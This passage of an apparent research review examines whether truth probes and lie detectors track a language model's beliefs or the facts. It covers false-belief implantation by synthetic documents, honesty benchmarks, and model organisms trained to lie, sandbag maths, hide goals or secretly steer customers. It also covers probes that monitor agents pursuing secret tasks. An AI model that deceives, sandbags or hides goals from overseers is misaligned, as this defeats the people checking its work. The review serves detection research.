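A further experiment makes it less likely that the document-trained models were only pretending. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt labeled the claim false and instructed the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed that prompt, the model no longer acted on the claim. By contrast, when they labeled every training document as false, only the egregious beliefs weakened.

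How well training implanted a false claim depended on how probable the claim was under the original model. The probability that model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions explained roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures of success. Its rating of a claim's plausibility predicted success much less well.

### Ordinary and adversarial probes

For the ordinary test, Slocum and colleagues trained logistic probes on layer 35 of each altered model, using 200 true and false answers to questions about what category something belongs to, such as whether a named airline is a company or a plant. They then gave the probe multiple-choice questions about the implanted claim, once with the true answer and once with the false one. They counted a success only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

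Document training had a high success rate for most claims, but not for the most egregious ones. If the probes had tracked the truth, they would have kept classifying the false answers as false. The results for subtle claims and earlier events are some of the most direct evidence that a truth probe can follow what a model has been taught instead of what is true.

Prompting also had a high success rate, even though prompted models often gave up the claims under pressure. When a system prompt told the model to scrutinise its beliefs, the probe's scores also fell more for these claims than for the document-trained ones. A high score can therefore reflect a temporary effect of the context, as with the role-played views.

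The adversarial test checks whether anything in the activations distinguishes the implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a single Llama 3.1 8B model, and included 20 facts they hadn't implanted in the test. They trained linear probes on 59 of these 60 topics, with claims labeled by whether they were actually true, and tested them on the remaining one. The probes therefore had to classify the implanted falsehoods as false, even if the model believed them.

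These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed all the events after the cutoff and three of the five earlier events. Broadly, the tests compare as follows:

| Claims | Applied to other tasks | Defended when challenged | Ordinary probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Yes | Often not | Mostly "true" | "False" |
| Trained, events | Yes | Yes | "True" | Mostly "true" |
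| Trained, subtle | Yes | Mostly | "True" | "False" |
| Trained, egregious | Less often | Sometimes | Less often "true" | "False" |

A probe trained on ordinary facts classifies the subtle false claims as true, while one trained to contradict the implanted beliefs classifies the same kind of claim as false. A probe can therefore learn to contradict the model if its training labels do, as in Gorbett and colleagues' work on TruthfulQA.

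Slocum and colleagues describe the claims that were not detected as linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge. That seems too strong, because the experiment shows only that a direction learned from 59 other topics didn't distinguish the remaining claim from genuine knowledge, and a different direction might.

### Belief or familiarity?

A model that has read 40,000 documents about baking at 450°F has become very familiar with the idea. A probe that measured only familiarity would also give the claim a higher score after training. The table shows what several kinds of probe should do if the model comes to believe a false claim:

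| What the probe reads | The claim, before training | The claim, after | Its negation, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact | Low | Low | High |
| Familiarity of the subject | Low | High | High |
| What the training documents assert | Low | High | Low |
| The model's belief | Low | High | Low |

As their main control, Slocum and colleagues implanted true claims by the same procedure as the false ones. Both kinds of claim then have traces of synthetic text, so an adversarial probe can't succeed by detecting those traces. When the researchers left out the implanted true claims, the probes detected more of the false events from before the cutoff, so the training does leave such traces.

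This control helps establish why an adversarial probe classifies an implanted claim as false, but it doesn't test whether the ordinary probe classifies one as true merely because it is familiar. An implanted true claim should get a high score from the ordinary probe whether that probe reads facts, familiarity or belief.

The ordinary test doesn't rule out that the probe responds to familiarity. Both options appear in every question, so a probe that responded to which one was more familiar would reverse its verdicts on both. That could explain why the true answer's score fell as the false answer's rose, though extra familiarity with the false answer doesn't obviously explain the fall by itself.

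The egregious claims provide better evidence. They had as many training documents as the others, yet the probes classified them as true less often, so exposure during this training can't be the only factor. But the inverse square law appears in a vast number of ordinary texts, and the model's older familiarity with it may have outweighed its familiarity with the inverse cube law.

Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into simpler features, to find out what the adversarial probe had learned. The probe's direction drew on features for false statements and conspiracy theories, but also on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal something is. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" far more often than web pages do, so the probe may have detected implanted claims partly by how unusual the documents made them sound. Slocum and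 colleagues therefore caution that a model may believe a claim even if a probe can identify it as implanted.

### Four worlds and one frozen direction

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) provide a stronger control in *Social Priors*. They wrote four sets of documents about why people use AI assistants, all based on the same 1,625 situations. Most users want to help others in the first set, exploit others in the second, advance their own legitimate goals in the third, and simply finish the task in the fourth. They trained Qwen3-32B on each set in three separate runs, producing 12 models.

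They fitted Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction once, on the original Qwen3-32B. The training statements were about city locations and Spanish vocabulary, with equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences. They then applied this direction, unchanged, to each new model and calculated

own-world advantage = score of the model's own world − average score of the other three

In each of the four groups of models, the frozen direction scored the world described in their training documents higher than the rival worlds. The advantage also appeared with nine separate claims about each world, so it didn't depend on one sentence. In the trained models, the direction still separated held-out true and false statements about ordinary facts, with AUROCs of 0.94 to 1.00.

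This is good evidence that the probe doesn't read facts, even if we don't know which of the four worlds is closest to reality. What actually motivates AI users is the same for all 12 models, so a probe that read facts would rank the four claims in the same order in every model. Here the order changed with the training documents.

Freezing the direction also rules out one form of the familiarity objection. Kumar and colleagues fitted the direction before the new training, so it couldn't have adapted to traces of synthetic text. The direction could still respond to familiarity if it already did before that training, so they also tested negations.

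If a model believes that most users exploit others, negating that claim should lower its probe score, while negating rival claims should raise theirs. A probe that only detected whether the subject was familiar would not show this contrast. Kumar and colleagues report the expected pattern in all 12 models. They had also told the model that wrote the training documents never to say what users' motives are not, so the negated sentences are unlikely to have been familiar.

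That leaves the last two rows of the table. A model could represent what its documents assert without accepting it, and that representation would also reverse under negation. The models' behaviour helps distinguish this from belief, because they acted on the claims in situations quite unlike the documents. Models trained on the exploitative world attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. In a game where a player can send up to $10 to a partner who may return some of it, they sent an average of $0.08 to a person with a record of exploiting others, but $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the return. A model that merely remembered the documents' claims would probably not behave like this.

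A model probably has no firm belief about the main motive of AI users, so the beliefs in this study may be as easy to implant as beliefs about events after the training cutoff. The study therefore doesn't show that the frozen direction would track the change if training made a model reject a fact it had learned well.

### Beliefs supplied in the prompt

Familiarity would be easier to rule out if a model could believe a claim it had never seen in training. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to create such a model. They again trained models on synthetic documents, but the documents covered many different false facts, and each followed a prompt that contained its fact inside a special tag. They wanted the model to treat any new fact in that tag as its own knowledge.

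On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B acted on a new false fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The beliefs were weaker than those from training on a single fact, especially when a user argued back. The larger Qwen3.6-27B models usually followed the fact but mentioned the prompt, and they acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt at most 20% of the time.

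Sutradhar and Roger didn't use a truth probe. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation in a middle layer is steering the model towards. They counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken". These are the average counts just after the model had read a fact in the tag:

| Model | False fact | True fact |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.534 | 0.007 |
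| Trained on one fact, reading that fact | 0.006 | – |
| Trained on one fact, reading other false facts | 0.324 | – |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | 0.013 | 0.010 |

The result in the last row can't be due to familiarity with the particular falsehoods, because the model hadn't trained on them. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave similar results, so the signal hadn't moved to where the old lens couldn't find it.

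But a lack of words for falsehood doesn't show that the model believes what is in the tag. It may have learned not to evaluate whatever appears there. The training also made it less critical in general. When ordinary false statements appeared in the system prompt without the tag, the count was 1.74 for the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 for the trained ones.

Training a model on a single false fact can also make it more credulous. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as the "Ondari River", were real. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%, compared with 34% for models trained on one unrelated false fact each. A higher probe score after training might therefore partly reflect a general willingness to accept claims. Comparing rival worlds helps here too, because greater credulity alone should raise the scores of all four.

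### Testing the probe with beliefs that the probe has verified

These experiments risk being circular. To test whether a probe reads belief, researchers need to know that the model believes the implanted claim. But Slocum and colleagues include the probe's output in their definition of how deeply a model believes something, and Kumar and colleagues use their probe to help confirm that the training worked. If a high probe score is used as evidence that the model holds the belief, it can't also be independent evidence that the probe reads belief.

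The reasoning isn't entirely circular, because all three studies also measure behaviour. A researcher could use behaviour alone to decide which claims a model believes before looking at the probe. Slocum and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of this kind. For document-trained models, both behaviour and the ordinary probe indicate weaker belief in the egregious claims. For prompted models the two disagree, since the probe classifies as true claims that the models often drop. They also disagree on the subtle claims, where behaviour indicates firm belief but an adversarial probe can still detect the claims. Slocum and colleagues have good reasons not to treat detection as disbelief, but if a high score supports belief and a low one needn't count against it, the probe can hardly ever show that an implant has failed.

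Sutradhar and Roger used their lens for a more demanding comparison, fact by fact. For each of 80 false facts, they compared the lens's count of falsity words with how often a model still asserted the fact after two objections. Across models, the two measures agreed. The original model had the highest counts and still asserted the facts in only 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the model trained to accept tagged facts. But within that trained model, the counts didn't predict which facts it would keep asserting (a rank correlation of 0.03).

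After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the correlation became −0.37, which is in the expected direction. That stage rewarded the model for acting on the facts without mentioning the prompt, the same behavior Sutradhar and Roger use to measure belief. They acknowledge that this makes the measure harder to trust, because the model may have learned to hide where a claim came from without believing it more firmly.

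A probe can't always be checked against a model's behaviour, because that behaviour can be inconsistent. One model in Slocum and colleagues' study used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

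## Why must lie detectors be tested where the model is wrong?

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. *The MASK Benchmark* adds that the speaker must want somebody to accept the statement as true, but neither definition requires the statement to actually be false. A probe that reads truth can therefore mistake honest errors for lies, as in the example of Sydney and Canberra. How often it does so depends on how often the model is wrong.

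Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no assertions. It has the right belief about 900 of the questions and a wrong one about the other 100, and it lies 20% of the time in both groups. On a yes-or-no question, contradicting a wrong belief produces the right answer, so there are four kinds of assertion:

| | Honest | Lie |
|---|---|---|
| Right belief | 720, all true | 180, all false |
| Wrong belief | 80, all false | 20, all true |

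A perfect truth reader used as a lie detector flags all 260 false statements, of which 180 are lies and 80 are honest errors. It misses the 20 lies that happen to be true. Its precision, the share of flagged statements that are lies, is 180/260, or 69%. Its recall, the share of lies that it flags, is 180/200, or 90%.

The truth reader makes all these mistakes on the 100 questions where the model is wrong, and it misclassifies the model's answer to every one of them. On the other 900, it catches every lie and flags no honest answer as a lie, just as a perfect belief reader would.

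More generally, if the model is right about a fraction a of the questions and lies at a rate r, the truth reader has

recall = a

false-alarm rate = 1 − a

precision = ar / [ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)]

Precision gets much worse when lies are rare. If the same model lied in only 1% of 1,000 statements, the truth reader would flag nine of the ten lies but also 99 honest errors, so only 8% of the statements it flagged would be lies.

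Real probes may flag fewer honest errors as lies than this, because some errors look much like correct answers in a model's activations, as Cheang and colleagues found.

Some lie detectors seem to rely on whether a statement is correct. In one scenario from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a model plays a Boeing spokesperson and gives a truthful answer. A general deception probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on overt lies correctly did not. The paper suggests that the second probe may depend more on whether an answer is correct, which would help only when the model has its facts right. Language models that judge human writing can also confuse being wrong with being deceptive. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), when a Mistral model wrongly called truthful texts deceptive, its most common reason was that they misrepresented facts or science.

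### Tests that leave out the model's mistakes

Many tests can't reveal this problem because they include only questions that the model answers correctly. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built one such test from trivia questions. They asked each model every question twice, first with a system prompt that encouraged honesty and then with one that encouraged lying. They kept a question only if the model also answered it correctly under a neutral prompt, which they took as evidence that the model believed the correct answer. Von Klinski and colleagues used a similar filter in their persona tests.

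The filter is useful because it shows that a model that gives a wrong answer when told to lie isn't simply mistaken. But in the example, it also removes the whole bottom row of the table, so lying and falsehood can't be told apart, like the two labels on the ally trials of Jayabahu's game.

Researchers can establish what a model believes without checking whether its answers are correct. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, define a lie by the model's belief and point out that a lie can be true. In one test, they asked models multiple-choice exam questions ten times under neutral conditions and kept the questions that got the same answer every time, whether right or wrong. They then added a hint from a supposed answer key. They counted an answer as deceptive if it switched to the hint and honest if it stayed with the original belief. On Qwen3.5 models with at least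 9 billion parameters, their most flexible probe separated deceptive from honest answers almost perfectly.

This design improves the test by allowing it to include wrong beliefs, but the overall score doesn't show how well the probe does on them. Large models are probably right about most exam questions that they answer the same way ten times, so a probe that reads truth rather than belief might also score well. The tested probe also read the model's reply to a follow-up question about whether it would have given the same answer without the key. It may therefore have detected that the model relied on the key, and a model that trusted the key might also have changed its belief.

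An overall score can hide a serious weakness. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for detectors on two Llama models. The test data mixed lies the models were instructed to tell with lies they told unprompted. At the thresholds used, the detectors caught only 9% and 2% of the unprompted lies. The paper doesn't take this as strong evidence that the detectors are broken, because the missed lies were subtle.

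The perfect truth reader has a similar weakness. Its AUROC is 0.90 over all 1,000 assertions but 0 on the 100 where the model is wrong, so those 100 need to be scored separately.

### Measuring belief and accuracy separately

*The MASK Benchmark* measures honesty separately from correctness. Each of its 1,500 examples contains a proposition, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%", and the correct answer. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the proposition, for instance by assigning it the role of someone who would benefit. Separate neutral prompts elicit the model's belief.

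The researchers ask the neutral question three times and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. A second language model converts each response into a position on the proposition. If the answers are inconsistent, the model has "no belief" and its statement doesn't count as a lie. Otherwise, a program compares the statement with the belief to score honesty, and the belief with the correct answer to score accuracy.

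In the example, this would classify all four groups correctly. The 20 true lies count as lies because they contradict the model's belief, and the 80 honest errors count as honest but inaccurate.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). An evaluation that counted correct answers as honesty would have rated these models as more honest.

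The labels are imperfect. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic labels in 86.4% of cases. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, using a prompt meant to remove the pressure to lie, and its replies matched their labels 83.6% of the time. The honesty score doesn't count evasive answers as lies, so a model that dodged every question would be scored as perfectly honest.

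Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, is a collection of lies and honest replies for testing detectors. It too defines lies by the model's belief, but how it establishes the belief depends on the setting. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used four of its settings:

| Setting | What counts as a lie |
|---|---|
| Instructed deception | The model, told to deceive, gives a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise answers correctly |
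| Harm pressure, choice | It chooses a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions |
| Harm pressure, knowledge | It denies knowing an answer when the user states a harmful purpose |
| Convincing game | It claims the opposite of its established description of itself |

The first setting requires the model to know the right answer. The second could include wrong beliefs, but Cooney and colleagues describe it as contrasting correct answers to harmless versions of a question with incorrect answers to a harmful one. If so, it also leaves out cases where the model's belief is wrong. The last two concern the model's own knowledge and identity, so they don't test errors about the world.

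Cooney and colleagues also found many doubtful labels in the second setting, whose questions come from a multiple-choice exam on dangerous knowledge. They estimate that about a third of the exam may be mislabelled, including questions with ambiguous answers. They had a language model check the answer marked as correct in each Llama 3.3 70B sample, and it disagreed in 13% of the honest samples and 34% of the lies. This may be because models are less sure of their answers to badly written questions and so change them more often, without intending to lie.

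Goyal and colleagues trained probes on instructed deception and tested them on the other three settings. With all the data and access to the most layers, the average AUROC was 0.99 on instructed deception and 0.67 on the other settings. On harm-pressure choices, it was about 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. Lies in that setting are supposed to be wrong answers, which a probe that reads truth would detect, so reading truth instead of belief can't easily explain this failure. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to detect the instruction to lie.

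### Why trustworthy labels are scarce

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Their main concern is strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. This is narrower than lying, but identifying either requires knowing what the model believes. They describe three obstacles.

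First, apparent deception may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door to go and play in the garden may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it probably isn't reasoning about what the owner believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may also be following a learned response. It might know that the answers are false, or it might have learned that the name changes which answer is right. Researchers can test for a deceptive strategy by varying the situation and checking whether the behaviour changes as that strategy would require.

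The second obstacle is role-play. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a secret service agent who has a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that everything was secure, but it surrounded the dialogue with descriptions of the agent's posture and expression, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was most likely to have written prompts from this dataset, it often guessed an AI researcher. Like a novelist writing a liar's dialogue, the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

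An early version of a harm-pressure test had a related problem. Its prompt asked for a single letter and included a claim that the right answer would help the user build a biological weapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter but immediately revealed the deception by explaining that it had done so to obstruct the user.

Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept this identity even after they told it to stop role-playing, though it almost always dropped the roles that the MASK prompts gave it. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same lasting effect, so obedience to the system prompt can't fully explain the result. If Gemini really believed it was Qwen, saying so was an honest error.

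Labelling a model's honest mistake as a lie adds noise and also biases the test towards the wrong detector. A detector that tracks truth is marked right for flagging the mistake, while one that tracks the model's beliefs is marked wrong for not flagging it.

Smith and colleagues consider five ways round these problems and find that none is sufficient by itself:

| Workaround | Remaining problem |
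|---|---|
| Detect statements that the model believes to be false, without requiring an intention to deceive | Researchers still need to know the belief, and wrong answers can't stand in for lies because models make mistakes |
| Label examples by the model's written reasoning | Deception that the model doesn't write down would count as honest |
| Train a known belief into the model | Researchers must check that training worked, using much the same methods as for any other belief |
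| Study deception that arises naturally, especially in models that take actions | Actions can reveal beliefs, but there are more possible explanations for them |
| Rely on detectors trained on simple cases to generalise | They might, but confirming it requires labelled examples of the harder cases |

They consider labels from written reasoning sound for the models of the time, but expect these labels to become less dependable as models do more without writing down their reasoning. They don't think the problem is insoluble, and are most hopeful about studying models in complex tasks where a model's actions can contradict what it says.

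### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues tried to provide better labels by combining two of these workarounds. They first surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and, for most of them, found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. For example, one model was supposed to believe its user was female and keep this secret, but in new situations it assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

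They then trained 13 models of their own from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Between them, the models had seven kinds of hidden behaviour, such as inventing academic citations, deliberately doing badly at maths in English, or treating the user as a woman. Each model mentioned its behaviour in its written reasoning but denied it in its reply.

To train a model, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour and collected the original model's responses to about 2,000 questions. A second model lightly edited the responses for consistency. The researchers then trained the original model on the edited responses without the system prompt, so that it would behave as if the prompt were still there.

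They checked the beliefs by discarding any response whose reasoning contained no clear sign of them. But they had trained the models on written reasoning, so a model's reasoning might not reflect how it reached its reply. They therefore also tested some of the beliefs indirectly. For example, a model that assumes its user is a woman should translate "I went to the bakery" into French using "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. On new questions of this kind, the older version of Qwen assumed the intended gender 60% of the time and the newer one 78%. The models that sandbagged in maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions.

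The researchers evaluated four detectors, including a well-known probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), which they trained on statements paired with honest or deceptive system prompts. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements passed, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the medians:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
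|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Output probabilities for 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The fourth detector was another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which judged the written reasoning along with the reply. It reached 0.82 on the trained lies, but the test favored it because the researchers had kept only lies whose written reasoning revealed the belief. They would have discarded lies whose reasoning showed no sign of the belief, which are the kind this detector would miss.

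Some of the other detectors' decline comes from their thresholds. The Goldowsky-Dill probe still tended to score lies higher than honest replies (its AUROC was 0.75), yet its balanced accuracy was barely above chance. Cooney and colleagues had set each threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions, and these thresholds evidently didn't suit the trained models.

To separate the effect of training from that of the subject matter, the researchers also gave the system prompt about the user's gender to an ordinary Qwen model, without fine-tuning it. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on this model, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline on the trained version. The other two detectors were close to chance, so they apparently can't detect this kind of lie even when a prompt induces it.

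Cooney and colleagues also corrected an earlier result from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who had reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. The method as described averaged the token scores in each honest reply and set the threshold at the level that 1% of replies exceed. The released code instead pooled the tokens from all the replies and set the threshold at the level that 1% of tokens exceed. This can make the threshold too low if the highest-scoring replies are short, since they contribute few tokens. With the calibration corrected, detection on the role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

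### The circularity of verifying a hidden belief

To show that a model organism is lying, researchers have to show that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. Their tests can therefore include only lies that some method has already detected. If the lies that escape every current method are also harder for probes to detect, these tests will overstate how well the probes work.

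Cooney and colleagues don't consider any of the other ways to establish a model's belief sufficient alone. Researchers can ask the model in another context, but it might not hold the same belief in the context where it lies. They can train it to confess, but the training might create the belief it is meant to reveal. They can also look for the belief in the activations, but that again requires a dependable way to read them.

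A model's statements about itself are also a weak basis for labels. Llama 3.3 70B, without any special training, falsely attributed hidden goals or similar traits to itself by answering "yes" to 4 of 22 questions. A model can be mistaken about itself as well as about the world, and a detector shouldn't classify those mistakes as lies.

The 13 models also don't provide the cases that ordinary tests lack, where the model is wrong. The behaviours they deny are real, so their denials are false, and the honest answers used for comparison are meant to be true. Basing the labels on evidence of belief is better than taking them from an answer key, but a detector that perfectly tracked the facts about each model, and not its beliefs, would still pass.

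### The same models, tested again

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results with larger probes and more data. They trained their probes on 163,016 conversations, mostly artificial, in which the context or common knowledge shows whether the final reply is false. They then tested the probes on seven of the models from Cooney and colleagues and one new model. They compared each model's denials of its own hidden goal with its honest denials of goals it didn't have, leaving out the written reasoning. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a belief about the user's gender.

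These results make the failure of earlier probes look less fundamental. But comparing how likely the model was to give each of the two possible replies to "Did you respond truthfully?" worked as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the main probe. So a probe wasn't needed to get the information. The AUROCs also don't show how well a threshold chosen on other data would work.

The lowest AUROC, 0.63, was for the model that sandbags in maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has the hidden goal when someone asks about it without context. When they put an example of the behaviour in the context, the AUROC rose to 0.93. If they are right, the model's original denial was an honest error, and the probe was right not to flag it as a lie.

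Lie detectors should be tested on cases like this, but the label here is in dispute. The researchers kept only denials that a judge had flagged as lies based on the model's written reasoning. That reasoning therefore suggests that the model knew about its behaviour, while the probe suggests that it didn't. The researchers found some support for the probe using a separate method, in which a language model interprets activations. Even so, researchers can't use this case to test the probe if they trust it whenever it disagrees with the label.

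Their new model allows a clearer comparison because it secretly steers business customers towards a fictional cloud company but behaves normally with users on a free plan. It tells both groups that it has no such goal. The probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers, with 2% false alarms, but only 2% of the denials to free users. A probe that read whether the hidden goal existed anywhere in the model would have flagged the denials to both groups. One that read the belief active in the conversation could produce these results, although arguably the model has no such goal when it talks to free users.

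### When a detector doesn't need to read belief

A detector can be useful even if it only finds something that tends to accompany lies. Cooney and colleagues call this the weak hope for lie detectors. The strong hope is that detectors will support confident claims about a model's beliefs, for example that there is less than a 5% chance it believes it has a particular goal. Cooney and colleagues consider the strong hope far out of reach of current methods, but the weak hope still plausible.

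Whether belief matters depends on what people use the result for. If the aim is to protect users from false information, the truth reader in the example is ideal, because all 260 statements it flags are false and could mislead a user, while the 20 lies it misses happen to give the user the right answer. Von Klinski and colleagues defend their definition of lying during role-play partly on these grounds.

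Belief is also secondary when the aim is to catch harmful actions. Hollinsworth and colleagues used their probes to monitor agents that had been told to carry out a secret task alongside their assigned one. They labelled each step by whether it advanced the secret task, so they didn't need to settle what the agent believed. Their best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 in two test environments, against 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions. In such an investigation, a moderately accurate detector can help people decide what to examine more closely, as long as they have time to deal with its false alarms.

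Looking directly for harmful behaviour can also reveal problems that a lie detector would miss. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model might pursue a bad goal without being aware of it. Even a perfect lie detector would not flag its denial then. A post on the AI company Anthropic's research blog notes that a lie detector can also miss concealment that involves no false statement, but argues that a reliable detector would still make hiding harder for a model.

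The weak hope isn't enough when the conclusion is about the model itself. Finding out whether a model deliberately gave false answers in a safety test requires distinguishing lies from mistakes, and so does relying on a model's denial that it has a dangerous goal. A detector checked only on questions the model gets right offers little reassurance in either case, because a truth reader would have passed the same check.

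## What would make a probe's reading the model's belief?

A probe can report what a model believes only if some state inside the model works as a belief. Philosophers have proposed conditions for this that researchers can test. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, starts with a more general question: when does a pattern of activations represent a property of a text, such as whether a word is a noun? Harding's answer is the three conditions mentioned earlier, each of which comes with a test:

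| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Information: the activations carry information about the property | A probe can predict the property from them |
| Use: the model uses that information for its task | Removing the information, and nothing else, makes the output worse |
| Misrepresentation: the activations can get the property wrong | Where they do, correcting them, and changing nothing else, makes the output better |

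The test for information rests on a standard formula. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is our uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so it sets a minimum for the information. If half of the statements are true, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about truth.

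The other two tests are harder, because nobody knows how the model's later layers use the activations. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers and sets two conditions, which real experiments can only approximate. An intervention counts as removing information about a property only if it makes the predictions of every successful and suitably simple probe for that property less certain, and leaves the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged. Without the second condition, the output might get worse for an unrelated reason.

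Suppose the language model BERT classifies the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, shifting the activation until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT classify the sentence as grammatical. Harding includes misrepresentation because a model's representations should help explain its failures as well as its successes.

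This condition is especially important for truth probes. If the model that wrongly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia holds that belief in a state that represents truth, the state has the wrong value for that statement, and correcting it should move the model towards answering "Canberra". But a probe that reads truth perfectly already scores the statement as false, so its reading needs no correction even though the model still makes the mistake. Whatever the probe has decoded therefore can't explain the mistake, and it can't be a belief about the world if it could never be wrong.

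*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves the third condition out of a general account of representation, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success in a particular domain. That may be a good reason to drop the condition for representations in general, but it is harder to drop for belief, because we need the concept of belief to describe honest errors.

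### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, apply similar ideas to belief itself. They are the philosophers who devised the example of the nephew who reverses his uncle's share tips. They propose four criteria, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

| Criterion | What it requires | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right where the model should have true beliefs | Score the probe on simple, settled facts |
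| Coherence | Related statements get compatible values | Compare "The cup is to the right of the dog" with "The dog is to the left of the cup", or join two statements with "and" |
| Uniformity | The same way of decoding the state works across subjects | Fit the probe on cities and apply it to numbers |
| Use | The model relies on the state to decide what to output | Change the state and see whether the output changes as the new belief would predict |

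They illustrate use with a model that must choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. It should choose the umbrella. If researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", it should choose the newspaper. This test checks a consequence of the belief as well as whether the model judges the sentence true.

The uniformity criterion is partly a matter of convenience. A model might track truth differently in every domain, but its beliefs would then be hard to find. Herrmann and Levinstein allow more complicated decoding, such as reading complex sentences at later layers, as long as the method as a whole works across subjects.

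The accuracy criterion rewards agreement with the facts, which seems to conflict with the aim of finding beliefs that may be false. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it by arguing that true beliefs should help explain why language models perform so well. If a model's internal markers of truth were mostly wrong and this didn't hurt its performance, there would be little point in calling them beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein also considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, since a model trained on misleading text might reasonably believe falsehoods. They rejected this because reasonableness is much harder to test than truth.

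They solve this by requiring accuracy only on questions where the model should know the answer. They compare this with interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. An interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, but makes no such assumption about monetary policy. After learning the language, the interpreter can discover what the speaker is wrong about. Similarly, researchers would first validate a probe on easy facts and then use it to look for false beliefs.

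Restricting the test to facts the model knows again leaves out the statements that could distinguish a truth reader from a belief reader. A truth reader would also meet the coherence and uniformity criteria, because the facts are consistent with one another in every domain. Only the use criterion could favour the belief reader, and only if the test includes statements the model gets wrong.

Herrmann and Levinstein call Harding's misrepresentation condition redundant, because anything that represents truth could assign a statement the wrong value. They are right about the definition, but a researcher with a new probe doesn't yet know whether the probe has found something that represents truth. One way to find out is to check whether the probe's reading is wrong when the model is wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein mention using statements that a model probably gets wrong, but they expect suitable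 datasets to be unusual for highly capable models. Researchers can now create such datasets by training false beliefs into a model.

### Pushing activations along a truth direction

As an example of a test for use, Herrmann and Levinstein cite the experiments in which Marks and Tegmark added a probe's direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words. They scaled the direction so that, from the probe's perspective, it would turn the average false training statement into the average true one. If D is the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", the effect is

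effect = (D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

For example, if D averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and the shift raises the latter to 0.4, the effect is 0.8 / 1.0 = 0.8. They also did the reverse, subtracting the direction from true statements. These are some of the results:

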